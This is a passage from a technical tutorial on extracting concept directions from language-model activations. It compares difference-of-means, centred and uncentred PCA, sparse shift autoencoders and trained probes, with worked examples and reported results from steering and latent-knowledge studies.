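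The last assumption matters most for choosing pairs. Suppose some pairs change only sentiment and others change both sentiment and tense, but no pair changes tense alone. The sentiment vector v₁ can be recovered, but the tense vector v₂ could be replaced by v₂ + cv₁ for any number c. After adjusting the amount of sentiment, the replacement would give the same differences, with the same number of nonzero entries for almost every pair. Adding pairs that change only tense would resolve the ambiguity. But the assumption can also hold without isolated changes, even when every pair changes all but one of the varying concepts.

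Under the first three assumptions, with no limit on nonzero entries, the learned vectors are correct only up to an invertible linear mixture. Under all four, with β set to the true average number of changes, the vectors are identifiable up to order and scale. The researcher then has one vector per concept but doesn't know which concept each represents, how long it should be or which direction is positive. Joshi and colleagues suggest determining this by steering with each vector and reading the output.

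The experiments used the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are correlations between each known concept and its best-matching learned dimension, averaged over concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders that other researchers trained on single activations instead of differences between activations. The linear probe used the labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
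|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method had its largest advantage on correlated concepts in simple data, where the theory predicts an advantage. On the three sets of real text, the labelled probe did better than the method, by a wide margin for sycophancy and refusal.

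Joshi and colleagues also learned an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. Activations shifted by this vector were closer to the real French ones than activations shifted by vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders. A gender vector learned from short biographies produced female pronouns in generated text at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's vector did.

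Identifying concepts and steering were less closely linked than the theory suggests. The proof assumes that the code has exactly one entry per varying concept, but the number of varying concepts is rarely known for real text. In the language-model experiments, the code had as many entries as the activation. When Joshi and colleagues gave the code more entries than there were concepts, its match with the known concepts fell substantially, but steering accuracy rose.

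### Correlated concepts and their side effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlation between concepts these methods tolerate. They generated more than 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They made one value of a concept occur more often with one value of another, for instance positive sentiment with science. Then they measured, in two small models, how well each method's features matched the true labels.

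Labelled probes kept the same quality up to a correlation of 0.5 and remained the best method up to 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders started lower, but their quality stayed level up to 1.0. The result at 1.0 is hard to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues note, no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. They add that even a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other make separation possible in theory. In a factorial table, those examples would fill the empty cells, though an estimate from so few prompts would be imprecise.

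They also steered with the feature that best matched each concept. For sparse shift autoencoders, the effect on the intended concept averaged 0.29 to 0.50 times the summed effects on the others, depending on the model and the correlation in the training sentences. The features hardly interacted, since adding the separate effects of two features predicted their combined effect with an R² of at least 0.98 for every autoencoder tested. Each feature therefore had its own predictable side effects on other concepts, even when the correlation was only 0.1.

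## Extracting with principal components

PCA of differences can fail completely on pairs from which difference-of-means gets a usable vector. This usually happens because most PCA software first centres its input by subtracting the mean, which for a set of differences is Δ.

### A fault in a steering library

The open-source library repeng makes steering vectors from contrast pairs and can use PCA to do so. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad describes how the library's pca_diff method handled a fixed-anchor design, which compared one prompt, such as "Tell me about oceans.", with a list of baseline words.

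At every layer, the resulting vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negatives alone. The library had returned the main direction along which the baseline words differ from one another, and the ocean prompt had no influence on it. Split-half stability was about 0.1 to 0.4 for PCA, compared with about 0.98 for difference-of-means. The PCA direction therefore depended heavily on which words were on the list. The 0.98 doesn't prove that Δ was right, since both halves share the anchor's peculiarities.

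bamdad filed the problem as issue 77 in repeng's repository and limited the claim to pairs with a constant positive. A separate fault affected all of the library's PCA vectors. For activations with more than 500 entries, the software chose a randomized algorithm without fixing its random seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on every run. Strong concepts hardly changed, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Switching to the exact algorithm fixes this.

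### What centring removes

PCA looks for the unit vector u that makes the average of (u·dᵢ)² as large as possible. Write each difference as dᵢ = Δ + rᵢ, where the remainders rᵢ average to zero. Then

(u·dᵢ)² = (u·Δ)² + 2(u·Δ)(u·rᵢ) + (u·rᵢ)²,

and the middle term averages to zero. In matrix form, the average outer product of the differences is

(1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = ΔΔᵀ + C,

where C is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how they vary around their mean. Uncentred PCA finds the leading direction of the whole sum. Centred PCA works with rᵢ in place of dᵢ, which deletes ΔΔᵀ and leaves only C. Whatever the pairs have in common, including the concept, no longer affects the result.

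Adding the same vector to every difference tests whether a library centres them, because it changes Δ but not C. If the output stays the same apart from its sign, the library centres the differences.

What remains in C depends on the design:

| Design | Covariance of the differences, C |
|---|---|
| fixed anchor | covariance of the negatives |
| all-pairs | covariance of the positives plus covariance of the negatives |
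| matched pairs | variation of the concept's effect across contexts, plus wording noise |

With a fixed anchor, subtracting the mean difference cancels the anchor and leaves each negative's deviation from the average negative, with its sign flipped. Squaring removes the sign, so the cosine of 1.000 is an algebraic identity and would appear in any model. In an all-pairs design, every positive is paired with every negative, so the two classes vary independently and their covariances add. If both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ, then C = 2Σ. Shuffling matched pairs leaves Δ unchanged but gives roughly the same C as the all-pairs design, because each difference then contains two unrelated contexts instead of a shared one that cancels.

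A small example shows both forms of PCA at work. Let the anchor be (4, 0) and the negatives (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so that Δ = (4, 0). The differences are (4, −3), (4, 3), (4, −1) and (4, 1). For u = (a, b), the average of (u·dᵢ)² is

16a² + 5b².

Uncentred PCA picks the first axis because 16 exceeds 5. Centring makes every first entry zero and leaves 5b² along the second axis, so centred PCA picks the second axis, which is perpendicular to Δ.

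Switching off the centring doesn't always help. With the anchor at (2, 0), the average becomes 4a² + 5b², which is largest along the second axis, so uncentred PCA returns that axis too. Difference-of-means still gives (2, 0).

Uncentred PCA recovers Δ exactly in the first case only because the negatives vary at right angles to Δ. If the negatives varied by the same amounts along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the first component would point about 9 degrees away from Δ. In general, uncentred PCA gives a compromise between Δ and the directions in which the differences vary most.

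### Matched pairs with uneven effects

Centred PCA can find the concept in matched pairs if the concept shifts some contexts further than others. Suppose the difference within pair i is dᵢ = aᵢv + noise, where v is the concept direction and the sizes aᵢ average 1. Centring reduces the concept's contribution from (1 + Var(a))vvᵀ to Var(a)vvᵀ. If the sizes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the contribution shrinks from 1.04 to 0.04, a factor of 26. The concept is the first principal component only if the remaining variance along v exceeds the variance in every other direction.

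Sampling noise makes this harder, because 100 differences with 4,000 entries each will show some strong chance pattern. Let s be the concept's contribution along v divided by the noise variance of one entry, and let γ be the number of entries divided by the number of pairs. A standard approximation for large matrices gives the squared cosine between the first component and v as

(1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

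when s exceeds √γ, and about zero otherwise. The table applies it to the earlier example with 100 matched pairs, 4,000 entries, a concept of length 30 and a noise variance of 2 in each entry of a difference.

| Standard deviation of effect size | Cosine with v, centred PCA | Cosine with v, uncentred PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Difference-of-means also reaches about 0.96 in every row. Centring therefore does the most harm when the concept adds the same vector in every context, as the linear assumption requires, because the centred differences then contain only noise.

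The concept's effect may also vary in a direction other than v. In the invented statements about Paris, the true-minus-false differences were (2, 4) and (2, −4), and their mean was (2, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), so centred PCA returns the interaction with negation. Uncentred PCA also returns it, because the differences have a mean square of 16 along the second axis and 4 along the first.

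One advantage of uncentred PCA over the mean is that positive and negative effects can't cancel. If a concept moves half the contexts by v and the other half by −v, Δ is zero, but every difference still contributes vvᵀ. PCA therefore recovers a direction, though adding it would have opposite effects in the two halves.

### Making the mean zero

Centring has no effect if the mean of the input is already zero, so a researcher can keep the standard software and reverse the order of subtraction in half of the pairs. Reversing a difference does not change its outer product, because (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ. In the example with the anchor at (4, 0), reversing the first two differences gives (−4, 3), (−4, −3), (4, −1) and (4, 1). Their mean is zero and their average square is still 16a² + 5b², so centred PCA now picks the first axis.

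*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds a direction from slow to fast thinking by applying PCA to the differences from 4,000 pairs, half subtracted in one order and half in the other. To set the sign, it scores the slow-to-fast differences and flips the vector if their average score is negative. It uses another 2,000 pairs to test whether the component separates the two orders.

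Flipping the sign of each difference at random works almost as well as flipping exactly half of them. With n pairs, the average of the signs is typically about 1/√n away from zero, so centring removes about 1/n of ΔΔᵀ, or 1% for 100 pairs. With only four pairs, all the signs have a one-in-eight chance of agreeing, and centring then removes all of ΔΔᵀ.

Subtracting each pair's midpoint makes the overall mean zero. The positive activation becomes d/2 and the negative one −d/2, so PCA on both sets finds the same direction as uncentred PCA on the differences. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering framework that offers this method as "Center PCA", alongside a "Diff PCA" that works on the raw differences. The names can mislead, because Center PCA keeps the mean shift, whereas Diff PCA would lose it if the underlying routine centres its input. These repairs only restore uncentred PCA, so none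 of them helps when Δ is too short, as with the anchor at (2, 0).

Random signs do the opposite to difference-of-means, where they are supposed to destroy the concept. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering results, multiplies each difference by a random sign and averages them to get comparison vectors without a coherent link to the labels. It cautions that these vectors may still be geometrically related to the original direction. The algebra gives a reason. The average outer product of such vectors, over many draws of the signs, is

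(1/n)(ΔΔᵀ + C),

the same matrix that uncentred PCA analyses, divided by n. With the anchor at (4, 0), 16/21 of their average squared length, or 76%, lies along Δ. The comparison vectors are shorter than Δ, but after rescaling to the same length many of them would point largely along it or directly against it.

These details are easy to miss. Prothero, Hannig and Marron call centring "ever-present yet under-examined" in *New Perspectives on Centering* (2023). The toolkit described in *Dialz* (2025) uses PCA unless the researcher asks for the mean difference. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stacks and centres the differences from individual prompts, combines several leading directions and rescales the result to the length of the mean difference, Δ. If the centring subtracts the mean across prompts, those directions describe how the shift varies from prompt to prompt,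 and rescaling restores the length of Δ but not its direction.

### Random pairs in representation engineering

Zou and colleagues introduced PCA of differences with pairs whose differences already average close to zero. For functions such as honesty, they alternate the signs of the differences, which amounts to the repair described above. For concepts such as truthfulness, they pair examples at random without labels, which weakens the concept in the differences but keeps centring from removing it.

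To see by how much, suppose half of the prompts are positive and both classes have covariance Σ. A random pair has an even chance of containing one prompt from each class. Its difference then contains Δ or −Δ with equal probability, and otherwise it contains neither. The mean difference is therefore zero in the long run, and the average outer product is

½ΔΔᵀ + 2Σ.

If every pair matched a positive with a random negative, the uncentred second-moment matrix of the differences would be ΔΔᵀ + 2Σ. Pairing without regard to labels halves the concept's contribution, ΔΔᵀ, and leaves 2Σ unchanged.

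The next table shows how long Δ must be for PCA to recover it. It assumes that context adds a variance of 9 in one direction, that wording adds 1 in every direction, and that Δ is perpendicular to the context direction. It ignores sampling noise, and every row except the last uses uncentred PCA.

| Pairs | Average square along Δ | Average square along context | Length of Δ required |
|---|---|---|---|
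| matched | ‖Δ‖² + 2 | 2 | any |
| fixed anchor | ‖Δ‖² + 1 | 10 | above 3 |
| positive with random negative | ‖Δ‖² + 2 | 20 | above 4.2 |
| random, unlabelled | ½‖Δ‖² + 2 | 20 | above 6 |

PCA can work with a shorter Δ when the pairs share a fixed anchor than when they are random, because only the negatives vary, but that Δ also contains the anchor's peculiarities. Matching the pairs has the largest effect because it removes the context that competes with the concept. Zou and colleagues likewise observed that PCA could give better results when the two prompts in a pair were similar apart from the concept.

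Scaling each difference to unit length stops a few unusually long differences from dominating. It also further reduces the concept's weight, because pairs from opposite classes tend to have longer differences.

With few pairs, the first component sometimes captures superficial features that happen to be in the sample instead of the intended concept. Zou and colleagues, who typically used between 5 and 128 pairs, report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average for this reason. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the standard deviation of accuracy over 15 trials ranged from 0.3 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model, the layer and the source of the prompts.

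Labels can make a large difference. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared the PCA method with logistic regression, which uses the labels, at detecting hallucinations with Llama-3.1-8B. On one question-answering dataset, the PCA method reached 77.3% accuracy, against 92.8% for logistic regression at a single layer. On a second dataset, the figures were 54.5% and 57.8%. But when they transferred the directions from question answering to hallucinations in general, the PCA method did better, with 80.1% against 71.0%.

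The AxBench comparison by Wu and colleagues includes two PCA baselines for which finding the concept is harder than it is for PCA of matched differences. One takes random pairs from the activations of all tokens in all training texts, so Σ also contains differences between words. The other applies centred PCA to the positive examples alone, so it can find the concept only if some tokens in those texts express it more strongly than others. Poor results from either baseline would therefore be weak evidence about PCA on well-matched pairs.

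### When centring removes the nuisance

In some designs the researcher doesn't know which prompt in a pair shows the concept. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model represents as true without telling the model or the probe which answers were correct. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true, but the procedure doesn't record which.

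Subtract the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes". Let ℓ be the effect of the word "Yes" instead of "No", let t be the effect of a true answer instead of a false one, and let sᵢ be +1 if "Yes" is the true answer and −1 if "No" is. Then

dᵢ = ℓ + sᵢt + noise.

If each answer is true for half of the questions, the truth component t cancels in the mean difference, so Δ = ℓ and difference-of-means would return a vector for the word "Yes". Centring the differences removes ℓ and leaves a covariance of ttᵀ plus noise, so PCA on the centred differences can recover the truth direction.

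More generally, if "Yes" is true for a share p of the questions, the mean is ℓ + (2p − 1)t, and truth keeps a fraction 4p(1 − p) of its contribution after centring:

| Questions where "Yes" is true | Mean difference | Contribution of truth after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ℓ | ttᵀ |
| 80% | ℓ + 0.6t | 0.64ttᵀ |
| 100% | ℓ + t | 0 |

The last row is an ordinary set of contrast pairs, in which the positive prompt always shows the concept. The operation that is correct in the top row ruins the result here, so the researcher has to know whether the concept keeps its sign from pair to pair.

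Burns and colleagues centred the activations by subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation. The difference between the two centred activations in a pair is dᵢ − Δ. They balanced the labels, so their experiments belong in the top row.

Their main method, contrast-consistent search, then trains a probe that converts each centred activation into a probability p of being true. For each question it minimizes the sum of two penalties:

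(p(Yes) − (1 − p(No)))² and min(p(Yes), p(No))².

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always answering one half, so the confidence penalty pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Neither penalty uses the correct answers. The result still has an arbitrary sign, and in their evaluations Burns and colleagues used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy.

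Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate, and centred PCA on the same pairs was 69.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after calibration, and logistic regression with the correct labels was 83.7% accurate. PCA was only two points less accurate than contrast-consistent search despite using neither penalty, which suggests that the pairs and the centring account for most of the accuracy. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. The gap was much larger on T0, where contrast-consistent search was 77.6% accurate and PCA was 58.9% accurate.

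### Other features that fit equally well

Centring removes the label word, but truth may not be the largest effect that remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the two penalties can't distinguish truth from other features of the questions. For any feature f that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal, a probe could output p(Yes) = f and p(No) = 1 − f. The probabilities add up to one and the smaller one is zero, so both penalties are zero and a probe for animals would fit as well as a probe for truth.

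The theorem shows that such a probe exists as a function, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair labelled the same review once as positive and once as negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. PCA then classified the reviews at chance (50%) but identified the added word with high accuracy. The results of contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting point, and many runs separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

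At first sight this is surprising, because both prompts in a pair end with the same word and subtraction should cancel it. It would cancel if the effects were additive. The result therefore implies an interaction, in which the added word changes how the model represents the difference between "positive" and "negative". If bᵢ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", the centred difference has the form

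sᵢt + bᵢw + noise,

where w is that interaction. The two features are independent, so the covariance contains ttᵀ + wwᵀ, and PCA chooses t or w mainly by length.

A more realistic experiment gave the same result. Farquhar and colleagues added to each prompt the opinion of a character called Alice, who judged each review positive or negative at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Exactly one label in each pair agrees with Alice, just as exactly one is correct, so agreement with Alice has the same structure in the pairs as truth. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

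The methods also did well here on the unmodified prompts, which is consistent with the accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported. The experiments show that this success depended on truth, or something correlated with it, being the most prominent difference left in those datasets.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", centring within them removes bᵢw and keeps sᵢt. In experimental design terms, this estimates and subtracts a separate mean for each level of the nuisance factor. The method relies on the clusters matching the nuisance factor. If they separated true answers from false ones instead, centring would remove the truth component.

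### Why two comparisons disagree

Two studies compared PCA of differences with difference-of-means and reached opposite rankings. In Im and Li, difference-of-means (Δ) outperformed PCA in all seven multiple-choice tests. The table gives the average probability of the target answer after adding each vector and after subtracting it. An effective vector should make the probability high when added and low when subtracted.

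| Behaviour | Δ, added | Δ, subtracted | PCA, added | PCA, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9% | 13.9% | 46.7% | 24.3% |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 24.3% | 64.3% | 51.5% |
| One-box tendency | 65.1% | 31.9% | 50.8% | 41.3% |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 23.3% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 14.4% | 36.2% | 32.6% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 22.1% | 54.5% | 33.7% |
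| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 28.2% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

The average gap between adding and subtracting the vector was 49 percentage points for Δ and 11 for PCA. For refusal, it made almost no difference whether the PCA vector was added or subtracted. GPT-4 rated open-ended answers on a ten-point scale, and the gap in ratings ranged from 0.22 to 2.66 points for Δ and from −0.46 to 0.14 for PCA.

Im and Li always subtracted the negative from the positive. They argue that PCA has no defined answer when every difference is the same vector, because the differences then have no variance, but this is true only of centred PCA. Uncentred PCA would return that vector's direction exactly, and so would centred PCA if the differences had alternating signs, as Zou and colleagues used for functions. Im and Li therefore appear to have tested a centred variant under the name of representation engineering.

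Centring may be only part of the explanation, because these pairs end in answer letters. If the letters are balanced, the letter effect a cancels in Δ, but C still contains aaᵀ. Centred PCA would then return the letter direction if nothing else varies more, and uncentred PCA would do the same if a is longer than v. A letter vector pushes the model towards the target on half of the questions and away from it on the other half, which is consistent with the small gaps in the table.

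Im and Li also ran PCA on the activations themselves instead of the differences. On all seven behaviours, adding the resulting vector gave target probabilities within half a percentage point of those from PCA on the differences. This is consistent with the letter dominating the activations at that token, since both forms of PCA would then find it, but Im and Li did not test whether their vectors encoded the letter.

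The vectors also differed in length. Im and Li gave the PCA vector a length of one, left Δ at its natural length, and tried the same multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, for both. If Δ was much longer than one, the PCA vector never shifted the activations as far. Their plots for corrigibility suggest that the PCA vector's direction was also wrong, since positive and negative activations overlapped along it.

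In a later study, *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that PCA did best. They steered models towards behaviours such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing requests, and counted an answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and stayed readable. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Source text | Activation used | Difference-of-means | PCA of differences |
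|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | last token | 0.767 | 0.827 |
| prompt only | average over tokens | 0.643 | 0.632 |
| prompt and answer | last token | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| prompt and answer | average over tokens | 0.786 | 0.826 |
| answer only | last token | 0.496 | 0.427 |
| answer only | average over tokens | 0.324 | 0.540 |

PCA did better in three rows, worse in two and tied in one, so its advantage depends on the source of the activations. Ye and colleagues also always subtracted negatives from positives. They describe the differences as "centered" but don't specify what they subtracted to center them. Subtracting the mean difference would leave only C, while subtracting each pair's midpoint or a mean shared by both classes would preserve Δ.

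Several features of the study favour PCA under either reading. The prompts had no answer letters, and the negatives followed the same template as the positives, which removes one obvious competing direction from C. The best-scoring setup used the activation at the last token before the model would start to answer. Some prompts probably prepared the model for the behaviour more strongly than others, and that variation would lie along v, where even centred PCA can find it. The study also set the range of steering strengths separately for each method, so a unit-length vector was at no disadvantage.

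Another experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that the PCA direction did contain the concept. When they removed this direction from vectors built from prompts with answers, steering success fell in all three models, for example from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma. Removing a direction that captured only irrelevant variation should have had little effect.

The lead over difference-of-means shrank when the pairs were matched more closely. In these pairs, the copy subtracted from each prompt kept the final question and the start of the answer but dropped the instruction and examples that induced the behaviour.

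| Model | Mean, ordinary negatives | PCA, ordinary negatives | Mean, closely matched | PCA, closely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.601 | 0.769 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.348 | 0.475 | 0.546 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.584 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.770 |

Closer matching helped the mean more than it helped PCA in every model. With only 16 prompts, contexts that don't cancel can leave a large error in Δ, so part of PCA's advantage may have come from loosely matched negatives. Each score is also the best from a grid of layers and strengths, and selecting the best can exaggerate small differences between methods.

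A direct comparison would run difference-of-means, centred PCA and uncentred PCA on the same pairs, scale the three vectors to equal length, and choose the layer using separate questions. For answer-letter pairs, it should also measure each vector's cosine similarity with the difference between "A" and "B".

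## Extracting with a trained probe

The weights that best separate positive from negative activations often don't align with the concept direction, because they also offset other variation among the prompts. Probe weights therefore tend to be better for detecting a concept than for steering towards it.

### How covariance tilts the weights

A probe gives each activation the score w·h. The mean scores of the two classes differ by w·Δ. If both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ, the scores in each class have variance wᵀΣw. The best linear classifier makes the gap large relative to the spread, so it maximizes

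(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Substituting w = Σ^(−1/2)z turns this into (z·Σ^(−1/2)Δ)² / ‖z‖², which is largest when z points along Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The best weights therefore point along Σ⁻¹Δ. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data from two normal distributions with equal covariance.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0), and suppose that within each class both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then Σ⁻¹Δ is a multiple of (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from Δ (a cosine of 0.78). The second entry has the same mean in both classes, so it can't identify the concept alone. It still gets a large weight because it predicts much of the noise in the first entry, and subtracting that noise makes the score more reliable.

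| Direction used for scoring | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| probe weights (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The accuracies assume normal distributions and equally common classes. Steering with the probe weights would lower the second entry by 0.8 for every unit added to the first, although the concept doesn't change the second entry. The weights point along Δ only if multiplying Δ by Σ leaves its direction unchanged, for instance when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

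### The case for using class means

For language models, the argument for class means goes back to Marks and Tegmark. They imagined a model with one direction for truth and a second, not at right angles to it, for an unrelated feature. If that feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of Δ, but logistic regression tilts away from it and misses the truth direction. They proposed "mass-mean probing", which keeps Δ as the truth direction and uses Σ⁻¹Δ only to classify new statements from the same distribution.

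Their steering tests with Llama-2 compared the two directions, both computed from plain city statements. The tests measured how well each direction changed the model's labels for statements about Spanish words, on the same scale as before, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success).

| Model and change | Logistic regression | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 13B, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
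| 70B, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Δ was far better in the smaller model, but not consistently better in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it raised the probe's score from the false mean to the true mean. For probe weights, this gives a length of ‖Δ‖ times the cosine between the weights and Δ, so logistic regression may have scored lower partly because its vector was shorter.

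Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing directions at the same level of side effects. Their results also favoured directions near Δ for steering, but Δ itself wasn't always best. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δ. That advantage shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for probing and steering.

### Converting weights into a direction

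Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor records none of it.

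Haufe and colleagues convert the weights by multiplying them by Σₕ, the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together:

a = Σₕw / Var(w·h).

Each entry of a is the slope from regressing that activation entry on the probe's score. If a share π of the prompts are positive, then Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. For the best linear weights this gives

ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)Δ,

which is a multiple of Δ. In the example with correlation 0.8 and equal classes, Σₕ has 1.25 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which points along Δ.

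Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 sensors and 1,000 measurements. The raw weights from three kinds of logistic regression had average correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true signal pattern. After conversion, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance between each sensor and the class label, which is proportional to Δ when there are two classes, matched the true pattern equally well.

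The conversion recovers Δ exactly for least-squares regression and for weights equal to Σ⁻¹Δ, but not in general for probes with a weight penalty. The next table uses the weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Direction of the weights | Cosine with Δ | Direction after conversion | Cosine with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
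| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | (0.93, 0.40) | 0.92 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1.25, 0.80) | 0.84 |

A heavy penalty keeps the weights close to Δ, so multiplying them by the covariance tilts them away from Δ, toward high-variance directions. For the same reason, researchers should not multiply Δ itself by the covariance.

Anyone with the labelled activations can compute Δ directly. The conversion is useful when only a published probe and some unlabelled activations are available, or when the probe was trained without labels, as in contrast-consistent search. If the probe's score partly tracks the topic, the converted direction will also include a topic component.

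*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in image classifiers, using concepts the researchers inserted themselves by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays and changing the parts of computer-generated birds. Comparing an image's activations with and without the change gave the true direction for that image. Δ was closer to the true directions than a classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on all three datasets, although the classifier separated the images better. Pahde and colleagues also point out that rescaling an activation entry affects the two methods in opposite ways. Multiplying the entry that carries the concept by 1,000 makes Δ 1,000 times larger there, but makes the weight from an unpenalized logistic regression 1,000 times smaller.

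### Probes with a fixed anchor

In a fixed-anchor design, the positive class is a single point, the anchor. A maximum-margin probe finds the point in the negatives' convex hull (the set of all their weighted averages) that is closest to the anchor. The probe's weight vector points from that point to the anchor, whereas Δ runs to the anchor from the mean of the negatives.

Suppose the anchor is (4, 0) and the negatives are (2, 2), (0, 0) and (−2, −2). Their mean is (0, 0), so Δ = (4, 0). The point of their hull nearest the anchor is (2, 2), so the probe's weights are (2, −2), at 45 degrees to Δ. Removing the baseline word at (2, 2) makes (0, 0) the nearest point, which turns the probe by 45 degrees but Δ by only 11 degrees.

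The two methods can agree closely when activations have thousands of entries. If the baseline words all lie at the same distance from their centre, in directions perpendicular to one another and to the anchor's offset from that centre, then the point of their hull nearest the anchor is their mean, and the probe points along Δ. The methods disagree more when some baseline words resemble the anchor or one another.

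A probe can also make the anchor's peculiarities more prominent. In the earlier calculation, a concept of length 4 and a peculiarity of length 2 gave Δ a cosine of 0.894 with the concept. Suppose the baseline words have variance 4 along the concept direction and 0.25 along the peculiarity, and that the two are uncorrelated. Σ⁻¹Δ divides each component by its variance, which gives 4/4 = 1 for the concept and 2/0.25 = 8 for the peculiarity. The cosine with the concept falls to 0.12.

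### Matched and balanced prompts

A standard probe ignores the pairing, and for the six invented reviews it pointed about 14 degrees away from the sentiment direction v. To use the pairing, the researcher can train a probe without an intercept on the within-pair differences, all labelled positive. An intercept would let the probe label every difference positive with its weights at zero. Statisticians call the logistic version conditional logistic regression.

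This probe only has to score each positive prompt above its own partner, not above every negative. The maximum-margin weights for the matched differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1) point along (1, 0), the direction of v. For the shuffled differences (1, −3), (1, −4) and (4, 7), they point along (10, −3), about 17 degrees from v. Shuffling therefore changes this probe but leaves Δ unchanged.

If the differences between paired prompts are normally distributed with covariance C, the best weights for scoring the positive prompt above its partner point along C⁻¹Δ. In matched pairs, the shared context cancels out of C, so only wording noise and variation in the concept's effect can turn the weights away from Δ. In an all-pairs design, C = 2Σ, so the weights point in the same direction as the pooled probe.

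Balancing a nuisance factor, as a factorial design does, removes it from Δ but not from the scores of individual prompts. Suppose that Δ = (1, 0), that wording has variance 1 in every direction, and that the answer letter shifts activations by +3 or −3 along (0.6, 0.8), equally often in both classes. If prompts are scored with Δ, changing the letter changes the score by 3.6, while changing the concept changes it by only 1. The probe's weights, Σ⁻¹Δ, are about (0.68, −0.43), so the letter changes its score by 0.36 and the concept by 0.68. The probe is better for reading the concept because its weights are tilted about 33 degrees away from Δ, which reduces the letter's effect on the score.

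### When two features always occur together

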